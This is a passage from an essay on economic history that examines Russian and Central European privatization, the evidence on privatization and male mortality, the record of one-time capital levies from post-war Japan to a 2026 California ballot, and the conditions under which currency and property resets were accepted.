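| LUKoil | 5% | 41 | 383 | 89% |
| Surgutneftegaz | 40% | 88 | 288 | 69% |

Outside businessmen, soon called the oligarchs, won the first three companies. Soviet-era managers won the other two, which they already ran, at much larger discounts, though the buyer of Surgutneftegaz also had to pay $227 million of the company's overdue taxes. When governments elsewhere have sold shares in state companies, the discount has averaged about 34 percent, so the oligarchs' discounts were not unusual by that standard. All 12 stakes together made up 8 to 10 percent of the stock market. The government gave away more than that in Gazprom, the gas monopoly, by exchanging shares worth about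 $2.5 billion for vouchers. Managers and workers received at least $1 billion of those shares.

The buyers also took large risks. The Communist candidate, Gennady Zyuganov, seemed likely to win the presidential election of June 1996 and cancel the sales. The investor George Soros reportedly advised Boris Berezovsky, who wanted Sibneft, to stay out because the stake was "worth nothing". The lenders would get the shares only after the election, so they had a strong reason to help Yeltsin win. Treisman thinks this timing was partly deliberate.

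These risks explain low bids better than they explain rigged auctions, since an honest rival would have faced the same risks from the Communists and the oil price. Treisman reports that more than once an excluded bidder tore open the envelope to reveal an offer tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars above the winning one. Some of those bidders may not have had the money. But if even one did, the stock market price is the wrong benchmark, because it was the price of a few shares and not of control over an oil company.

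The defence is stronger on how the companies performed afterwards. Between 1999 and 2003, oil output rose by 62 percent in the companies that went to oligarchs, 46 percent in those that went to their old managers and 15 percent in three that stayed with the state. These figures don't fit the claim that the oligarchs simply looted their companies, although those companies had been less productive than the others in 1996 and so had more room to improve. The oligarchs did cheat minority shareholders badly in the first three years. The figures don't show that the rigging was necessary, because the winner of an open auction would have had the same reasons to pump more oil.

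The new owners' property was not secure either. The police arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the head of Yukos, in 2003, and the state broke the company up over tax claims. In 2005 Gazprom, by then under state control again, paid $13 billion for nearly three quarters of Sibneft. The state had received $107 million for half of the company nine years earlier.

### Czech funds and Polish delays

If the trouble in Russia was that managers owned their own firms, the Czech scheme should have done better, since it gave workers no large block of shares in the firms where they worked. Czech citizens paid 1,035 crowns, about $35 or a week's wages, for a book of coupons worth 1,000 points. They bid the points for shares over several rounds, and between rounds officials raised the share prices of popular firms and lowered those of unpopular ones.

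Few people knew how to choose among hundreds of companies. Viktor Kožený, a young Czech who had studied at Harvard, founded a group of investment funds named after the university and promised to pay ten times the price of the coupon book after a year and a day. Other funds made similar promises, and millions of people signed up. Funds collected more than 70 percent of the points in the first round of privatization, so a few fund managers controlled most of what had been distributed equally before anyone had received a share.

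The Czech funds gave companies the large outside owners that Russian firms lacked. But the fund managers controlled other people's shares, and Czech law did little to stop them from abusing that control. Suppose a fund owns 20 percent of a company, enough to pick its directors. The fund's manager has the company sell a building worth 50 million crowns to the manager's private firm for 10 million. The company loses 40 million, of which the fund's investors bear 8 million and the other shareholders 32 million. The manager gains 40 million, while the manager's annual fee, typically 2 percent of the fund's assets, falls by only 160,000 crowns because the fund is worth 8 million less.

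Czechs called this tunnelling. Early rules didn't clearly forbid many such deals, the stock exchange had no effective regulator for years, and courts were slow. Kožený moved to the Bahamas, and a Czech court later convicted him of fraud in his absence. Other large funds belonged to banks in which the state still held big stakes. Those banks kept lending to firms their funds partly owned, and taxpayers eventually covered much of the loss.

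Poland argued about its mass privatization plan for so long that most of its recovery came before the plan began. Workers' councils had real power over their firms, and as Shleifer and Vishny (1994) point out, workers did not accept that the government had the right to sell the shares. The government sold some firms to investors, leased others to their employees and let weak ones close. Meanwhile it cut subsidies and opened the country to imports, so managers had to improve their firms or run out of money. Boycko and colleagues concede that many Polish firms began to restructure while the state still owned them.

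Poland's mass privatization came late, in 1995, and covered only about 500 firms. Adults could buy a certificate for 20 zlotys, about $8, which entitled them to shares in 15 funds. Each firm had one fund that held a third of its shares, which made that fund responsible for the firm. The funds performed poorly and their managers charged high fees, but this did limited damage because so much of the economy was outside the scheme by then.

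Poland's output was back to its 1989 level by 1996, while Russia's took until about 2007. Slower privatization does not explain the whole difference. Western governments cancelled half of what Poland owed them, and Poland did not go through the break-up of its state and currency. The Czechs, who privatized quickly, also had a much shallower slump than Russia. Still, Poland's record makes it hard to argue that reform fails unless a country gives away its firms at once.

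### What happened to the equal shares

*From Soviets to oligarchs* (Novokmet, Piketty and Zucman, 2017) combines national accounts, household surveys, tax data and lists of billionaires to study Russian incomes and wealth. Income per adult rose by about 40 percent between 1989 and 2016, but the gains were very uneven. The top tenth's share of income rose from under 25 percent around 1990 to more than 45 percent in 1996. According to Axios' *Thomas Piketty on the Russian kleptocracy*, the top 1 percent alone now receive more than 25 percent, a share similar to that in the United States. Household surveys had missed most of this rise in inequality because the very rich seldom answer them. Inequality rose far more in Russia than in China or the former communist countries of eastern Europe, and Novokmet and colleagues link the difference to the way Russia carried out its transition.

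Novokmet and colleagues also estimate how much wealth rich Russians keep abroad. Thanks to oil and gas, Russia has earned more from exports than it has spent on imports almost every year since the early 1990s, so its residents should have built up large foreign assets. Official statistics show only a fraction of them. Novokmet and colleagues put the hidden wealth at about three times the country's official net foreign reserves, or roughly as much as all the financial assets households hold inside Russia. Because the estimate is the gap between expected and recorded assets, it is sensitive to errors in the trade figures and to assumptions about investment returns. It also can't separate the profits of privatized firms from bribes, unpaid taxes or ordinary savings moved abroad for safety.

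Resale can explain only part of this inequality, because most of the shares were never distributed equally. *Let's Get Privatization Right This Time Around* (The Moscow Times, 2010), by a former adviser to the programme, reports that managers of the large companies took about a fifth of the shares and employees about 40 percent, while voucher auctions sold only 22 percent. A Gazprom worker received shares in what was by 2008 the world's fifth most valuable company, while a teacher or a soldier got only a voucher. Since fewer than half of Russians invested their vouchers, perhaps a tenth of the shares went to citizens who used the equal claim they had been given.

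Inflation made insiders' shares nearly free and left other people too short of cash to wait. It also reduced the real value of wages and pensions, which rose more slowly than prices. The bottom half of Russians received about 30 percent of all income around 1990 and less than 10 percent in 1996. The winners of loans for shares had barely taken over their companies by then, and several of those companies were deep in debt, so the scheme can't have caused the fall. Treisman adds that only eight of the 87 Russians on the 2008 *Forbes* list of billionaires had anything to do with it. Some of the others made their money from firms they had got cheaply in the voucher programme.

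Weak courts mattered even to people who kept their shares, as a comparison with housing shows. From 1991, Russia also let tenants take ownership of their state flats, mostly free of charge. This was unequal too, since a flat in central Moscow was worth many times one in a mining town, but millions of ordinary families still own what they received. People can live in a flat they own without relying on an honest manager, a dividend or a judge, and they would have to find somewhere else to live before selling it.

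The vouchers achieved some of what their designers wanted. When the programme ended on 1 July 1994, 40 million Russians owned shares and two thirds of industry was private, according to a later book by Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny, also called *Privatizing Russia*. In 1993, polls by Chubais's committee found that more than 60 percent of people supported privatization, and a song called "Wow! Wow! Voucher!" reached the hit parade. In the referendum that April, regions that had privatized more gave Yeltsin more support, even after adjusting for income and the share of people living in cities, though that may only mean that reform-minded regions did both. Communism did not come back, but it is impossible to say how much the vouchers, worth $6 each, contributed to that.

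### Did fast privatization cost lives?

As Russia's economy collapsed, premature deaths among men rose 68 percent, from 1,113 per 100,000 in 1990 to 1,875 in 1994, according to *Geographical divides in male premature mortality in the CEE–FSU European region*.

In 2009 David Stuckler, Lawrence King and Martin McKee argued in the medical journal *The Lancet* that privatization was partly to blame for the rise in male deaths after communism. They followed death rates among men aged 15 to 59 in the post-communist countries from 1989 to 2002. They counted a country as a mass privatizer if it had transferred at least a quarter of its large state firms within two years through vouchers and giveaways to insiders. Mass privatization was associated with a 12.8 percent rise in these death rates. They argued that private owners laid off workers, who lost their income and their company clinic and often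 drank more.

In *Mass Privatisation and the Post-Communist Mortality Crisis*, Earle and Gehlbach retested the link between mass privatization and deaths with three changes. They recalculated which countries had privatized quickly, allowed a short delay before the policy could affect deaths, and accounted for each country's existing trend. Any one change greatly weakened the link, and any two removed or reversed it, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Earle and Gehlbach also found no sign that Russian regions with more privatization had more deaths in the early 1990s, and little evidence that privatization had raised unemployment. In *Did Mass Privatisation Really Increase Post-Communist Mortality?* (2010), they note that the original link existed only among former Soviet countries, which suggests that something else about those countries may have been responsible.

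The Czech Republic is a better counterexample than Poland to the claim that fast privatization raised death rates. It gave away its firms as quickly as Russia did, and men there lived longer by the end of the decade. The World Bank's *Mass privatization and mortality* reports *The Economist*'s argument that Poland went through shock therapy without a rise in deaths like Russia's. But Poland freed prices quickly and privatized slowly, so its experience is weak evidence about fast privatization.

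Comparing towns within Russia avoids many of these problems. *The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns* (Azarova, Irdam and colleagues, 2017) studied 20 towns that each depended on one big employer. In ten of them, the employer had transferred at least 90 percent of its shares within two years, and in the other ten, it had transferred less than half. The researchers paired towns that were similar in 1991 in size, income, health care, pollution, death rates and other respects. In 2014 and 2015, interviewers went door to door and asked 13,932 people what had happened to their parents, siblings and husbands.

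The main analysis covered 12,086 men. Between 1992 and 1998, 10.6 percent of those in the fast towns died, compared with 9.3 percent in the slow towns. After adjustments for age, education, smoking, drinking and other factors, the death rate was 13 percent higher in the fast towns, with a margin of error from 1 to 26 percent. This is the best evidence for the charge against mass privatization, but it is fragile. The calculation seems to treat the men as independent cases, although men in the same town shared an employer and a hospital, and with only 20 towns the true margin is probably wider. In both groups 13 percent of the men had been unemployed, so layoffs can't easily explain the difference, but the loss of company clinics and housing might.

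Even if the 13 percent figure is right, it is small next to a 68 percent rise. Alcohol probably explains more of the increase. Mikhail Gorbachev's campaign against drinking cut male deaths sharply after 1985, and deaths climbed again as the campaign lapsed. *The changing relation between alcohol and life expectancy in Russia in 1965–2017* describes how state controls on alcohol then disappeared almost overnight and kiosks selling cheap drink appeared in every city, just as people were losing their jobs and savings. Some of the men who died in the early 1990s would have died sooner without the campaign. Fast privatization may well have added to the deaths in towns that relied on one factory for everything, but the evidence doesn't support blaming it for most of the increase.

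### Who wanted to change the result

In 2006 researchers interviewed 28,000 people in 28 post-communist countries, and the economist Irina Denisova and three co-authors used the answers to study who wanted privatization revised. On average, only 19 percent thought that privatized companies should stay with their owners without any change. The figure was 18.5 percent in Russia, as Treisman notes, and 13.3 percent in Hungary, which had sold many of its firms openly to foreign companies for cash. Treisman takes this as evidence that loans for shares did not by itself turn Russians against privatization. That seems right, but similar disapproval in other countries does not show that Russia's method was a good one.

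Most people who wanted privatization revised did not want the old system back. Roughly three in ten people wanted the state to take the companies back and keep them. Somewhat more would have let the owners keep them if they paid what the assets were worth, and others wanted a second, cleaner sale. People who had suffered hardship in the 1990s were more likely to want a change. By the definition used for other resets, people obeyed these privatizations without consenting to them, and twelve years after the last voucher expired most still regarded the result as provisional.

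Vladimir Putin took up the most moderate of these demands while running for president in February 2012, when he suggested that the businessmen who had gained from the sales of the 1990s make a one-off payment to settle the matter. He won the election but did not introduce the payment.

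## Taxing wealth once: why capital levies rarely work as planned

Putin's suggested payment would have been a capital levy, or one-time wealth tax. David Ricardo wanted one to pay off Britain's debts after the Napoleonic Wars, and John Maynard Keynes and Friedrich Hayek, who disagreed on most economic questions, both favoured one in 1940. O'Donovan (2021), in *One-off wealth taxes*, notes that governments have debated such levies far more often than they have used them.

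### A tax on decisions already made

Suppose a woman owns 1 million on 1 March, and in April the government announces a levy of 20 percent on whatever people owned that day. She owes 200,000 whatever she does next, so the levy gives her no reason to behave differently. An annual wealth tax of 2 percent might collect a similar amount over ten years, but it would also tax anything she saved from then on, so she might save less or move abroad.

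The levy still makes her poorer, and it can do damage if thousands of people have to sell shares or houses in the same month to pay it. Governments can avoid that by accepting instalments, as West Germany did, or by taking shares instead of cash. The argument also depends on two conditions that are harder to meet, which are that people don't see the levy coming and don't expect another.

*Capital Taxation in the Middle of History* (Hemel 2024) explains the second difficulty with two results from economic theory. In 1976 Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz modelled people who work in one period and live off their savings in the next. They showed that a government choosing its taxes at the start should tax wages but not savings. A tax on savings discourages saving, and it also discourages work, because today's wages will buy less later. In 1980 Stanley Fischer asked what the same government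 would choose at the end of the second period. By then people have already saved, so a tax can't discourage saving, and the government would do best to take all the savings and share them out.

The government in Fischer's model is honest and wants the best for its citizens, but once they have saved, breaking its promise does more good than keeping it. People who foresee this save less, which leaves less to share. Athenian jurors swore an oath to guard against this problem, known as time inconsistency. Real governments are always somewhere between the model's two periods, because some wealth already exists and they want people to create more.

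### What the fear of a second levy costs

Even a small chance of a repeat can drive money abroad. Suppose an investor had 200 and a 50 percent levy has just taken half. The remaining 100 would earn 8 percent over the next year at home, or 5 percent in a country beyond the tax office's reach. The investor puts the chance of another 50 percent levy at the end of the year at q. Expected wealth at home is then

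108 × (1 − q) + 54 × q = 108 × (1 − q/2)

| Chance of a second levy (q) | Expected wealth at home | Wealth abroad | Home return needed to match 5% abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 108 | 105 | 5% |
| 5% | 105.3 | 105 | 7.7% |
| 20% | 97.2 | 105 | 16.7% |

If there is no risk of a second levy, the investor keeps the money at home. A 5 percent risk removes almost all of the advantage of doing so, and a risk of about 5.6 percent removes the rest. At 20 percent, an investor who stays can expect to end the year with less than the original 100. The country can therefore lose the investment even if it never imposes a second levy.

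The result in this example depends on how soon people expect a second levy. A 20 percent chance spread evenly over ten years is only about 2.2 percent a year, so the home investment would have to earn 6.2 percent, and this investor would stay. Someone who dislikes risk would leave sooner, though a farm owner can't take the land along. Moving money also achieves little if the levy covers property abroad and officials can find it. Investors would face the same calculation after a one-time tax on AI company stock.

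### Months of warning

The First World War left its participants with enormous debts, and paying the interest meant high taxes for decades. A one-time levy on wealth offered a quicker way to repay the debt. Britain's Labour Party proposed taking 5 to 60 percent of fortunes above £5,000 to raise £3 billion, about half of Britain's debt excluding what it owed the United States. Labour never won the majority it would have needed to pass the levy. Swiss socialists got a levy onto the ballot in December 1922. Some wealthy people moved money out of the country before the vote, and 87 percent of voters rejected the proposal.

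Other countries went ahead. Germany's National Assembly passed a levy with rates of up to 65 percent in December 1919, after months of public argument, and Austria's parliament passed one the following summer. Both triggered substantial capital flight, according to O'Donovan. The levies weren't the only cause, since revolution and collapsing currencies also gave people reason to move money abroad.

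Inflation then greatly reduced the real burden on many of the Germans who had stayed. They could pay in marks over decades, and an instalment fixed in January 1920 lost more than 99 percent of its real value within three years. In Hungary, large landowners and small farmers united against a levy, and the government soon repealed it.

The economic historian Barry Eichengreen surveyed the history of capital levies in 1989. *Taxing Wealth & Enrichment* (Brassac, 2026) reports that he thought Italy came closest to success, in the 1920s. Italian rates ran from 4.5 to 50 percent, but owners had up to 20 years to pay. Spread over the full 20 years, even the top rate came to 2.5 percent of their original wealth a year, which many could pay out of rents and dividends. Eichengreen therefore considered it misleading to call the tax a capital levy rather than a tax on income from capital.

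Czechoslovakia did better at preventing capital flight because it acted before debating the levy. In late February 1919 the new state closed its borders, stamped the banknotes already in the country so that other Austro-Hungarian notes could not flow in, and held back part of the cash people brought for stamping. Parliament passed the levy only in April 1920, but the law taxed what people had owned on 1 March 1919, when the borders were shut. The government reserved the money for the costs of founding the state, which made a second levy seem unlikely. Eichengreen called the levy "marginally successful". It raised about half of what the government had expected.

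Much of the Czechoslovak levy fell on the German minority, which had no members in the assembly that passed it. Governments find it easiest to impose a levy on people with no political voice, and some have used levies to persecute them. Nazi Germany imposed one on Jews in 1938, and Turkey used one mainly against its Christians and Jews in 1942.

In 2013 the International Monetary Fund, relying on Eichengreen's survey, concluded that capital levies had failed to reduce public debt, largely because delay gave people time to avoid the levies or move their money. This is a fair description of Germany and Austria, but it fits the period after 1945 less well.

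### Japan closes the exits

Japan's levy was also known in advance. In November 1945 the American occupation authorities announced a plan to tax war profits at 100 percent and private fortunes at rates rising to at least 70 percent. They hoped to raise more than 100 billion yen. People began withdrawing their deposits to escape the new taxes, though many also needed the cash to live on.

On 16 February 1946 the Japanese government froze bank deposits and ordered people to exchange their banknotes for new ones, according to the Ministry of Finance's *Fiscal and Monetary Policies in the Environment of Postwar Inflation*. Most old notes would be worthless after 2 March, and each person could exchange only 100 yen. Anyone with more had to deposit the rest in a bank, which released only a monthly allowance. This brought cash that people had hidden from the tax office into accounts that officials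 could inspect. *The Capital Levy Law* (1946) then taxed what individuals had owned at the start of 3 March. The emperor did not sign the law until November, but the freeze had kept most of the money in place for eight months.

The first 100,000 yen of a household's wealth was exempt. Above that, the rates climbed in 14 steps from 25 percent to 90 percent. Applying them to four invented households gives these results:

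| Taxable wealth (yen) | Levy (yen) | Share taken |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 41,000 | 21% |
| 1,000,000 | 541,000 | 54% |
| 5,000,000 | 3,616,000 | 72% |
| 20,000,000 | 16,616,000 | 83% |

The richest of these households starts out 100 times as wealthy as the poorest and ends up 21 times as wealthy.

Owners could not avoid the levy by giving property away, because all but small gifts made after 15 November 1945 still counted as the giver's property. If an owner sold a house to a cousin far below its market value, the difference counted as a gift too. The law also discouraged owners from arguing that officials had valued their property too highly. If officials valued a house at 300,000 yen and the owner insisted on 150,000, the government could order the owner to sell it the house at that price and could pay in bonds.

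Owners could pay with frozen deposits or, if they were short of cash, with land, shares or other property. Most paid in kind, so they didn't have to sell everything at once, but the government then had property to sell.

Japan's levy fell on the richest 2 or 3 percent of households and raised over 10 percent of national income in the year it was collected, according to O'Donovan. According to Japan's Ministry of Finance, it probably hit people with between 300,000 and 1 million yen in wealth hardest. Even the imperial family had to pay, but the top rate applied in only 48 cases.

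A second measure fell mainly on companies. During the war the state had promised compensation to arms makers and to businesses it closed down. In October 1946 it imposed a tax of 100 percent on these claims, above a small allowance for each. Officially the tax raised 57.5 billion yen, 49 billion of it from companies. But a 100 percent tax on money the state owes amounts to a default, and much of this revenue was compensation the state no longer had to pay.

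The two taxes supplied most of a 28.6 billion yen transfer to the 1946 budget, roughly equal to that year's ordinary tax revenue. They did not stop inflation, and wholesale prices rose 55-fold between 1944 and 1948 as the government kept borrowing from the central bank, partly to pay for the occupation forces. Inflation did more than the levy to eliminate Japan's war debt. The levy is stronger evidence that a state can take wealth from the rich quickly than that it can repair its finances this way.

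Eichengreen attributed Japan's success to the occupation. An outside power could act without a long parliamentary debate, and later Japanese governments did not inherit the blame. The point about blame is persuasive, because an investor in 1955 had little reason to think that an elected government would repeat what the occupation had done. The lack of a long debate explains less, since a year passed between the announcement and the law. The freeze and the new notes probably mattered more than speed.

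### Farms and family companies

The occupation also forced changes in who owned land and companies. Under a law of October 1946, the government bought all the farmland of absentee landlords. Landlords who lived in the village could keep about one hectare of rented land, or four on the northern island of Hokkaido, and the government bought the rest. It sold the land to the tenants at the price it had paid, which was based on wartime values. Inflation soon made that price trivial, so landlords paid in 30-year bonds got very little for their land. The share of Japan's farmland worked by tenants fell from about 46 percent in 1945 to about 10 percent in 1950.

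Landlords sued, and in 1953 the Supreme Court ruled that they had received just compensation. They continued lobbying until parliament granted them modest payments in 1965, but the farmers kept the land.

The *zaibatsu* were conglomerates that rich families controlled through holding companies. The ten largest accounted for about a third of Japan's corporate capital at the end of the war. A commission took over the shares held by the families and their holding companies, paid the families in bonds they could not sell for ten years, and offered many of the shares to employees and the public. In 1949 individuals held nearly 70 percent of listed shares. Like many Russians with vouchers, they sold, and by the 1960s individuals held less than half. The break-up did more lasting damage to the family fortunes than to the business groups. Firms with old names such as Mitsubishi formed new groups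 by buying one another's shares, but the families did not regain control.

It is hard to say how much all this reduced the concentration of wealth, because the war had already reduced it so much. The economists Chiaki Moriguchi and Emmanuel Saez used tax records to show that the top 1 percent received nearly a fifth of all income before the war and less than a tenth after it. Most of the fall came before the occupation began, as the wartime state limited dividends and rents, and inflation accelerated. The largest estates lost about nine tenths of their real value between 1936 and 1945, and much of the remainder by 1949. The levelling therefore began before the levy, land reform and break-up, but these measures probably stopped the old fortunes from recovering once the economy grew again, since the top share of income stayed low for decades.

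### A cause that everyone can see

Eichengreen concluded that capital levies succeed only where important parts of the democratic process are suspended, as in Japan. O'Donovan and Brassac both object that Eichengreen's survey left out the European levies after the Second World War. An elected parliament passed West Germany's levy after years of argument. Belgium's levy had a rate of only 5 percent but raised about a fifth of a year's national income, and Dutch taxes on wealth and wartime gains raised about 15 percent.

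France's results were weaker. Its 1945 levy had top rates of 20 percent on wealth and 100 percent on wartime gains. The people who filed returns owned about 85 percent of all private wealth, but after deductions they owed only 3.7 percent of their taxable wealth. With inflation at around 50 percent a year, payments came to 2.1 percent of national income in 1946 and 1.2 percent in 1947. Brassac calls the levy fairly successful because it raised about what the government had expected. Almost any modest tax would meet that standard, but the levy did avoid causing a wave of asset sales.

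These governments had wartime controls on moving money abroad, which most rich countries have since abolished. They also had an obvious reason for the levy. O'Donovan argues that if the circumstances behind a levy are plainly exceptional, it would be irrational to expect another in ordinary times. Suppose, in the investor's example, that a comparable war has a 1 percent chance of breaking out each year and would lead to a levy half the time. Then q is 0.5 percent, and the return the investor needs at home rises only from 5 to 5.3 percent.

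A levy for everyday spending can't reassure owners that it won't be repeated, because the government always needs money. In 1999 Donald Trump proposed a levy of 14.25 percent on the largest American fortunes to pay off the federal debt. An owner who paid it could reasonably have expected another levy the next time the debt grew.

The historical record fits this argument fairly well. Italy imposed a second levy in 1937 to rearm, and Finland imposed levies in both 1941 and 1945, each time after fighting the Soviet Union. Neither country's first levy was its last, but the later ones were also connected with war. Italy's case is less reassuring, because its government was preparing for a war of its own choosing. Investors also kept lending to the United States after it cancelled its gold clauses in the Depression.

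There is less evidence from peacetime, and it is more mixed. After the 2008 financial crisis, Iceland introduced a tax on large fortunes that was supposed to last three years, and Ireland introduced one on private pension funds that was supposed to last four. Both governments extended the taxes, faced a backlash and let them expire. Irish pension savings kept growing, but the tax was only 0.6 percent a year, too low to be a severe test. Spain brought back its wealth tax in 2011 as a temporary measure, without setting an end date, and was still collecting it ten years later.

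In March 2013, Cyprus announced a much harsher levy of 6.75 percent on bank deposits of up to 100,000 euros and 9.9 percent on anything above that. It closed the banks so that nobody could withdraw money before parliament voted. Parliament rejected the levy, and the banks stayed closed for 12 days in all. The replacement plan spared small savers but turned 47.5 percent of large deposits at the country's biggest bank into shares. The economy was growing again by 2015, but foreigners' deposits kept falling every year until at least 2019. Foreigners who had chosen Cyprus as a safe place for their money had little reason to come back, even though the banking crisis was clearly exceptional.

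A government can also try to bind its successors. In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott suggested that workers in power might rationally adopt a constitution that stopped them from seizing capitalists' wealth. Hemel doubts that this is enough, because later courts can reinterpret a constitution and later governments can ignore it. A levy also leaves behind trained officials and a register of who owns what, which make the next one easier to collect. But Hemel adds that if low taxes let fortunes keep growing, voters may eventually demand a much larger seizure, and investors who foresee this could be more nervous than they would be under a moderate tax.

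In November 2026, 52 percent of California voters rejected a one-time levy of 5 percent on billionaires' wealth, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026). The money would have gone mostly to healthcare. Opponents had warned that billionaires would leave and the state would lose their income tax payments. Because opponents outspent supporters ten to one, the result is weak evidence of how many voters found that warning convincing. Voters also narrowly approved a ban on future state taxes on financial assets. State legislators can't override the ban, but voters can repeal it, and supporters of the defeated tax have already hinted at another attempt in 2028.

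## Why some resets were accepted and others were not

Californians could reject a levy before it took effect. In most earlier cases, people learned of a reset from a decree or a radio announcement and could only show afterwards whether they accepted it. The table compares twelve resets. A reset is "accepted", or legitimate, if even many of the people who lost from it obeyed it and did not reverse it. Insiders are people with early knowledge, friends in government or control of a firm. A dash means the question doesn't apply.

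| Reset | Old claims nearly worthless | Goods in the shops | Equal minimum per person | Small savers protected | Insiders profited | Losers compensated | State could enforce rules | Repeated | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1923–25 | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | In 1948 | Money yes, compensation no |
| United States, gold clauses, 1933 | No | Yes | — | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
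| Japan, levy, 1946 | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Unclear | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| West Germany, 1948 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| East Germany, 1990 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Soviet Union, 1991 | Partly | No | No | Partly | Unclear | No | Partly | By inflation | No |
| Russia, vouchers, 1992–94 | — | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
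| Brazil, 1994 | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | No | — | Yes | No | Yes |
| Argentina, 2002 | No | Yes | No | No | Unclear | Partly | Partly | No | Money yes, conversion no |
| Zimbabwe, 2006–09 | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| North Korea, 2009 | No | No | Per household | No | Partly | No | No | First since 1992 | No |
| India, 2016 | No | Yes | — | Yes | Unclear | No | Yes | No | Yes |

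Enforcement is the only feature that all six accepted resets share and all four rejected ones lack at least in part. But enforcement may be an effect of acceptance as well as a cause, because officials can easily enforce a rule that most people are willing to follow. Germany's settlement of 1925 also shows that a state can enforce its terms without winning consent, since creditors obeyed the law but then founded a party to oppose it.

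### Testing the other features

West Germany in 1948 and North Korea in 2009 both introduced a new currency with almost no warning and cancelled most of the money people held. German shops filled overnight, while food disappeared from sale in North Korea. In *The Winter of Their Discontent*, Haggard and Noland (2010) report that a North Korean central bank official said the aim was to curb private trade. So the government was trying to curb the markets where people would have spent their new money. Haggard and Noland expected the policy to require even more repression for as long as the state could not supply goods itself.

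An American poll of the US zone of Germany in July 1948 also suggests that goods mattered. People whose rations had improved were more likely to call the reform necessary and to trust the new mark. They all lived under the same conversion rules, so the rules can't explain the difference, though cheerful people may have answered every question more positively. Japan is an exception. It kept its capital levy despite desperate food shortages in 1946, perhaps because the levy fell on the richest 2 or 3 percent of households, who were not going hungry.

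Secrecy helped West Germany, but the Soviet Union and North Korea kept their plans just as secret and failed. Brazil openly introduced its transitional unit of account four months before the new notes, and succeeded. It did not need secrecy because it was not about to take anyone's savings. A government needs secrecy if it plans to take something that people could spend or hide first, but secrecy does not persuade them to accept the loss.

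People may give up a claim more easily once it is almost worthless, but this does not explain every case. West German savers in 1948 had already lost most of what their money could buy, whereas North Korean traders lost money that had bought rice the day before. But German creditors felt robbed in 1925, although they got back part of claims that had been worth nothing two years earlier. American bondholders gave up a valuable right to gold in 1933, and investors went on lending to the government.

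Giving everyone an equal minimum seems to make a reset more acceptable only if people can use it. West Germans could immediately spend their 60 marks on food. Every Russian also got an equal voucher, but it was worth little unless the firm whose shares it bought had an honest manager. Brazil's reset was accepted without an equal minimum.

Small savers got a favourable rate in East Germany in 1990 but not in West Germany in 1948. In a July 1948 poll, only a third of people in the American zone were satisfied with all the rules, and their most frequent complaint was the ten-to-one rate on small savings accounts. Even so, 90 percent thought the reform had been necessary. Better terms for small savers would have removed that complaint at little cost, but people may accept a reset without them, as West Germans did. After protests, North Korea raised its limit to 150,000 won in cash and 300,000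 won in bank deposits, according to Wikipedia's *2009 North Korean currency reform*, but this came too late, because people already had good reason not to hold won at all.

Insiders' profits discredited privatization in Russia, but selling firms openly doesn't guarantee public consent. Estonia and Hungary both sold many of their large firms openly. Yet *Everyone hates privatization, but why?* (Denisova, Eller and colleagues, 2011) describes a 2006 survey of 28 countries in which 44 percent of Estonians would have left the owners alone, compared with 13 percent of Hungarians. West Germans also thought that businessmen had profited too much from the 1948 reform. They may have minded less because the businessmen's hoarded goods reached the shops at once, and because a levy later took back part of the gain.

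Compensation had no consistent effect on whether people accepted a reset. It helped to calm West Germans after 1952 but not German creditors in 1925, and American bondholders accepted the loss of their gold clauses without it. Repeated resets also had mixed results. Zimbabweans abandoned a currency that had lost zeros three times in two and a half years, but Brazilians trusted the real after a series of failed currencies and price freezes. Babylonian kings cancelled debts for centuries and lenders kept lending, probably because they knew roughly what the next decree would cover.

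### Procedure, results and a lack of alternatives

People may accept a loss if they think the procedure was fair. Alvarado's *Compensation and Tax Fairness* draws on psychological research finding that, in politics, people care especially about whether officials treat everyone alike. West Germany's burden equalization of 1952 fits this account well, because the claimants took part in the negotiations. The currency reform of 1948 doesn't fit it at all, because foreign officials designed it in secret and nobody voted on it. Yet approval averaged about nine in ten, according to German History in Documents and Images' *OMGUS Survey of Trends in German Public Opinion (1945-49)*, a summary of 67 surveys by the American military government.

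Visible results better explain why West Germans accepted the 1948 currency reform, but not completely. In February 1949, 57 percent of people in the American zone said they could not make ends meet, yet approval of the reform remained very high. By July 1949, 48 percent felt better off than a year earlier and 17 percent felt worse off, according to German History in Documents and Images. People seem to have judged the reform more by whether their lives were improving than by whether they were comfortable.

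India's acceptance of its reset is harder to explain by results. Its withdrawal of banknotes in 2016 cut growth and failed to catch much untaxed wealth. Four months later, Prime Minister Modi's party won a landslide in Uttar Pradesh, the country's most populous state. Many things affect an election, but Modi had presented the policy as an attack on rich people's hidden cash, and voters may have tolerated hours in queues because they believed the rich were losing far more.

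People complied with resets more because they had no alternative than because they approved. West Germans had no other money to use in 1948, whereas Zimbabweans switched to American dollars as soon as they could. Argentines kept using pesos in 2002 even while suing over their lost savings.

### Conscripting wealth

Modi's appeal relied on the idea of equal sacrifice. The best evidence for that idea comes from ordinary taxes. In *Taxing the Rich*, Scheve and Stasavage (2015) collected the top income tax rates of 20 countries from 1800 to 2013. The rates were low throughout the nineteenth century, rose steeply in the two world wars and fell in the late twentieth century.

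In *Why Might Governments Tax the Rich?*, Scheve and Stasavage distinguish three arguments about fair taxation. Some people think everyone should pay the same rate. Others think the rich should pay a higher rate because they miss each dollar less. The third argument, which is compensatory, is that higher taxes on the rich can make up for other ways the state has favoured them. In the world wars, governments conscripted men but left fortunes alone, and factory owners profited from military orders. According to Scheve and Stasavage, the compensatory argument won over people who would normally have preferred one rate for all.

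Canada's income tax shows the argument's influence. The finance minister was still rejecting such a tax in April 1917. In May the government announced conscription, and trade unions and the left demanded a "conscription of wealth". The government introduced an income tax bill in July.

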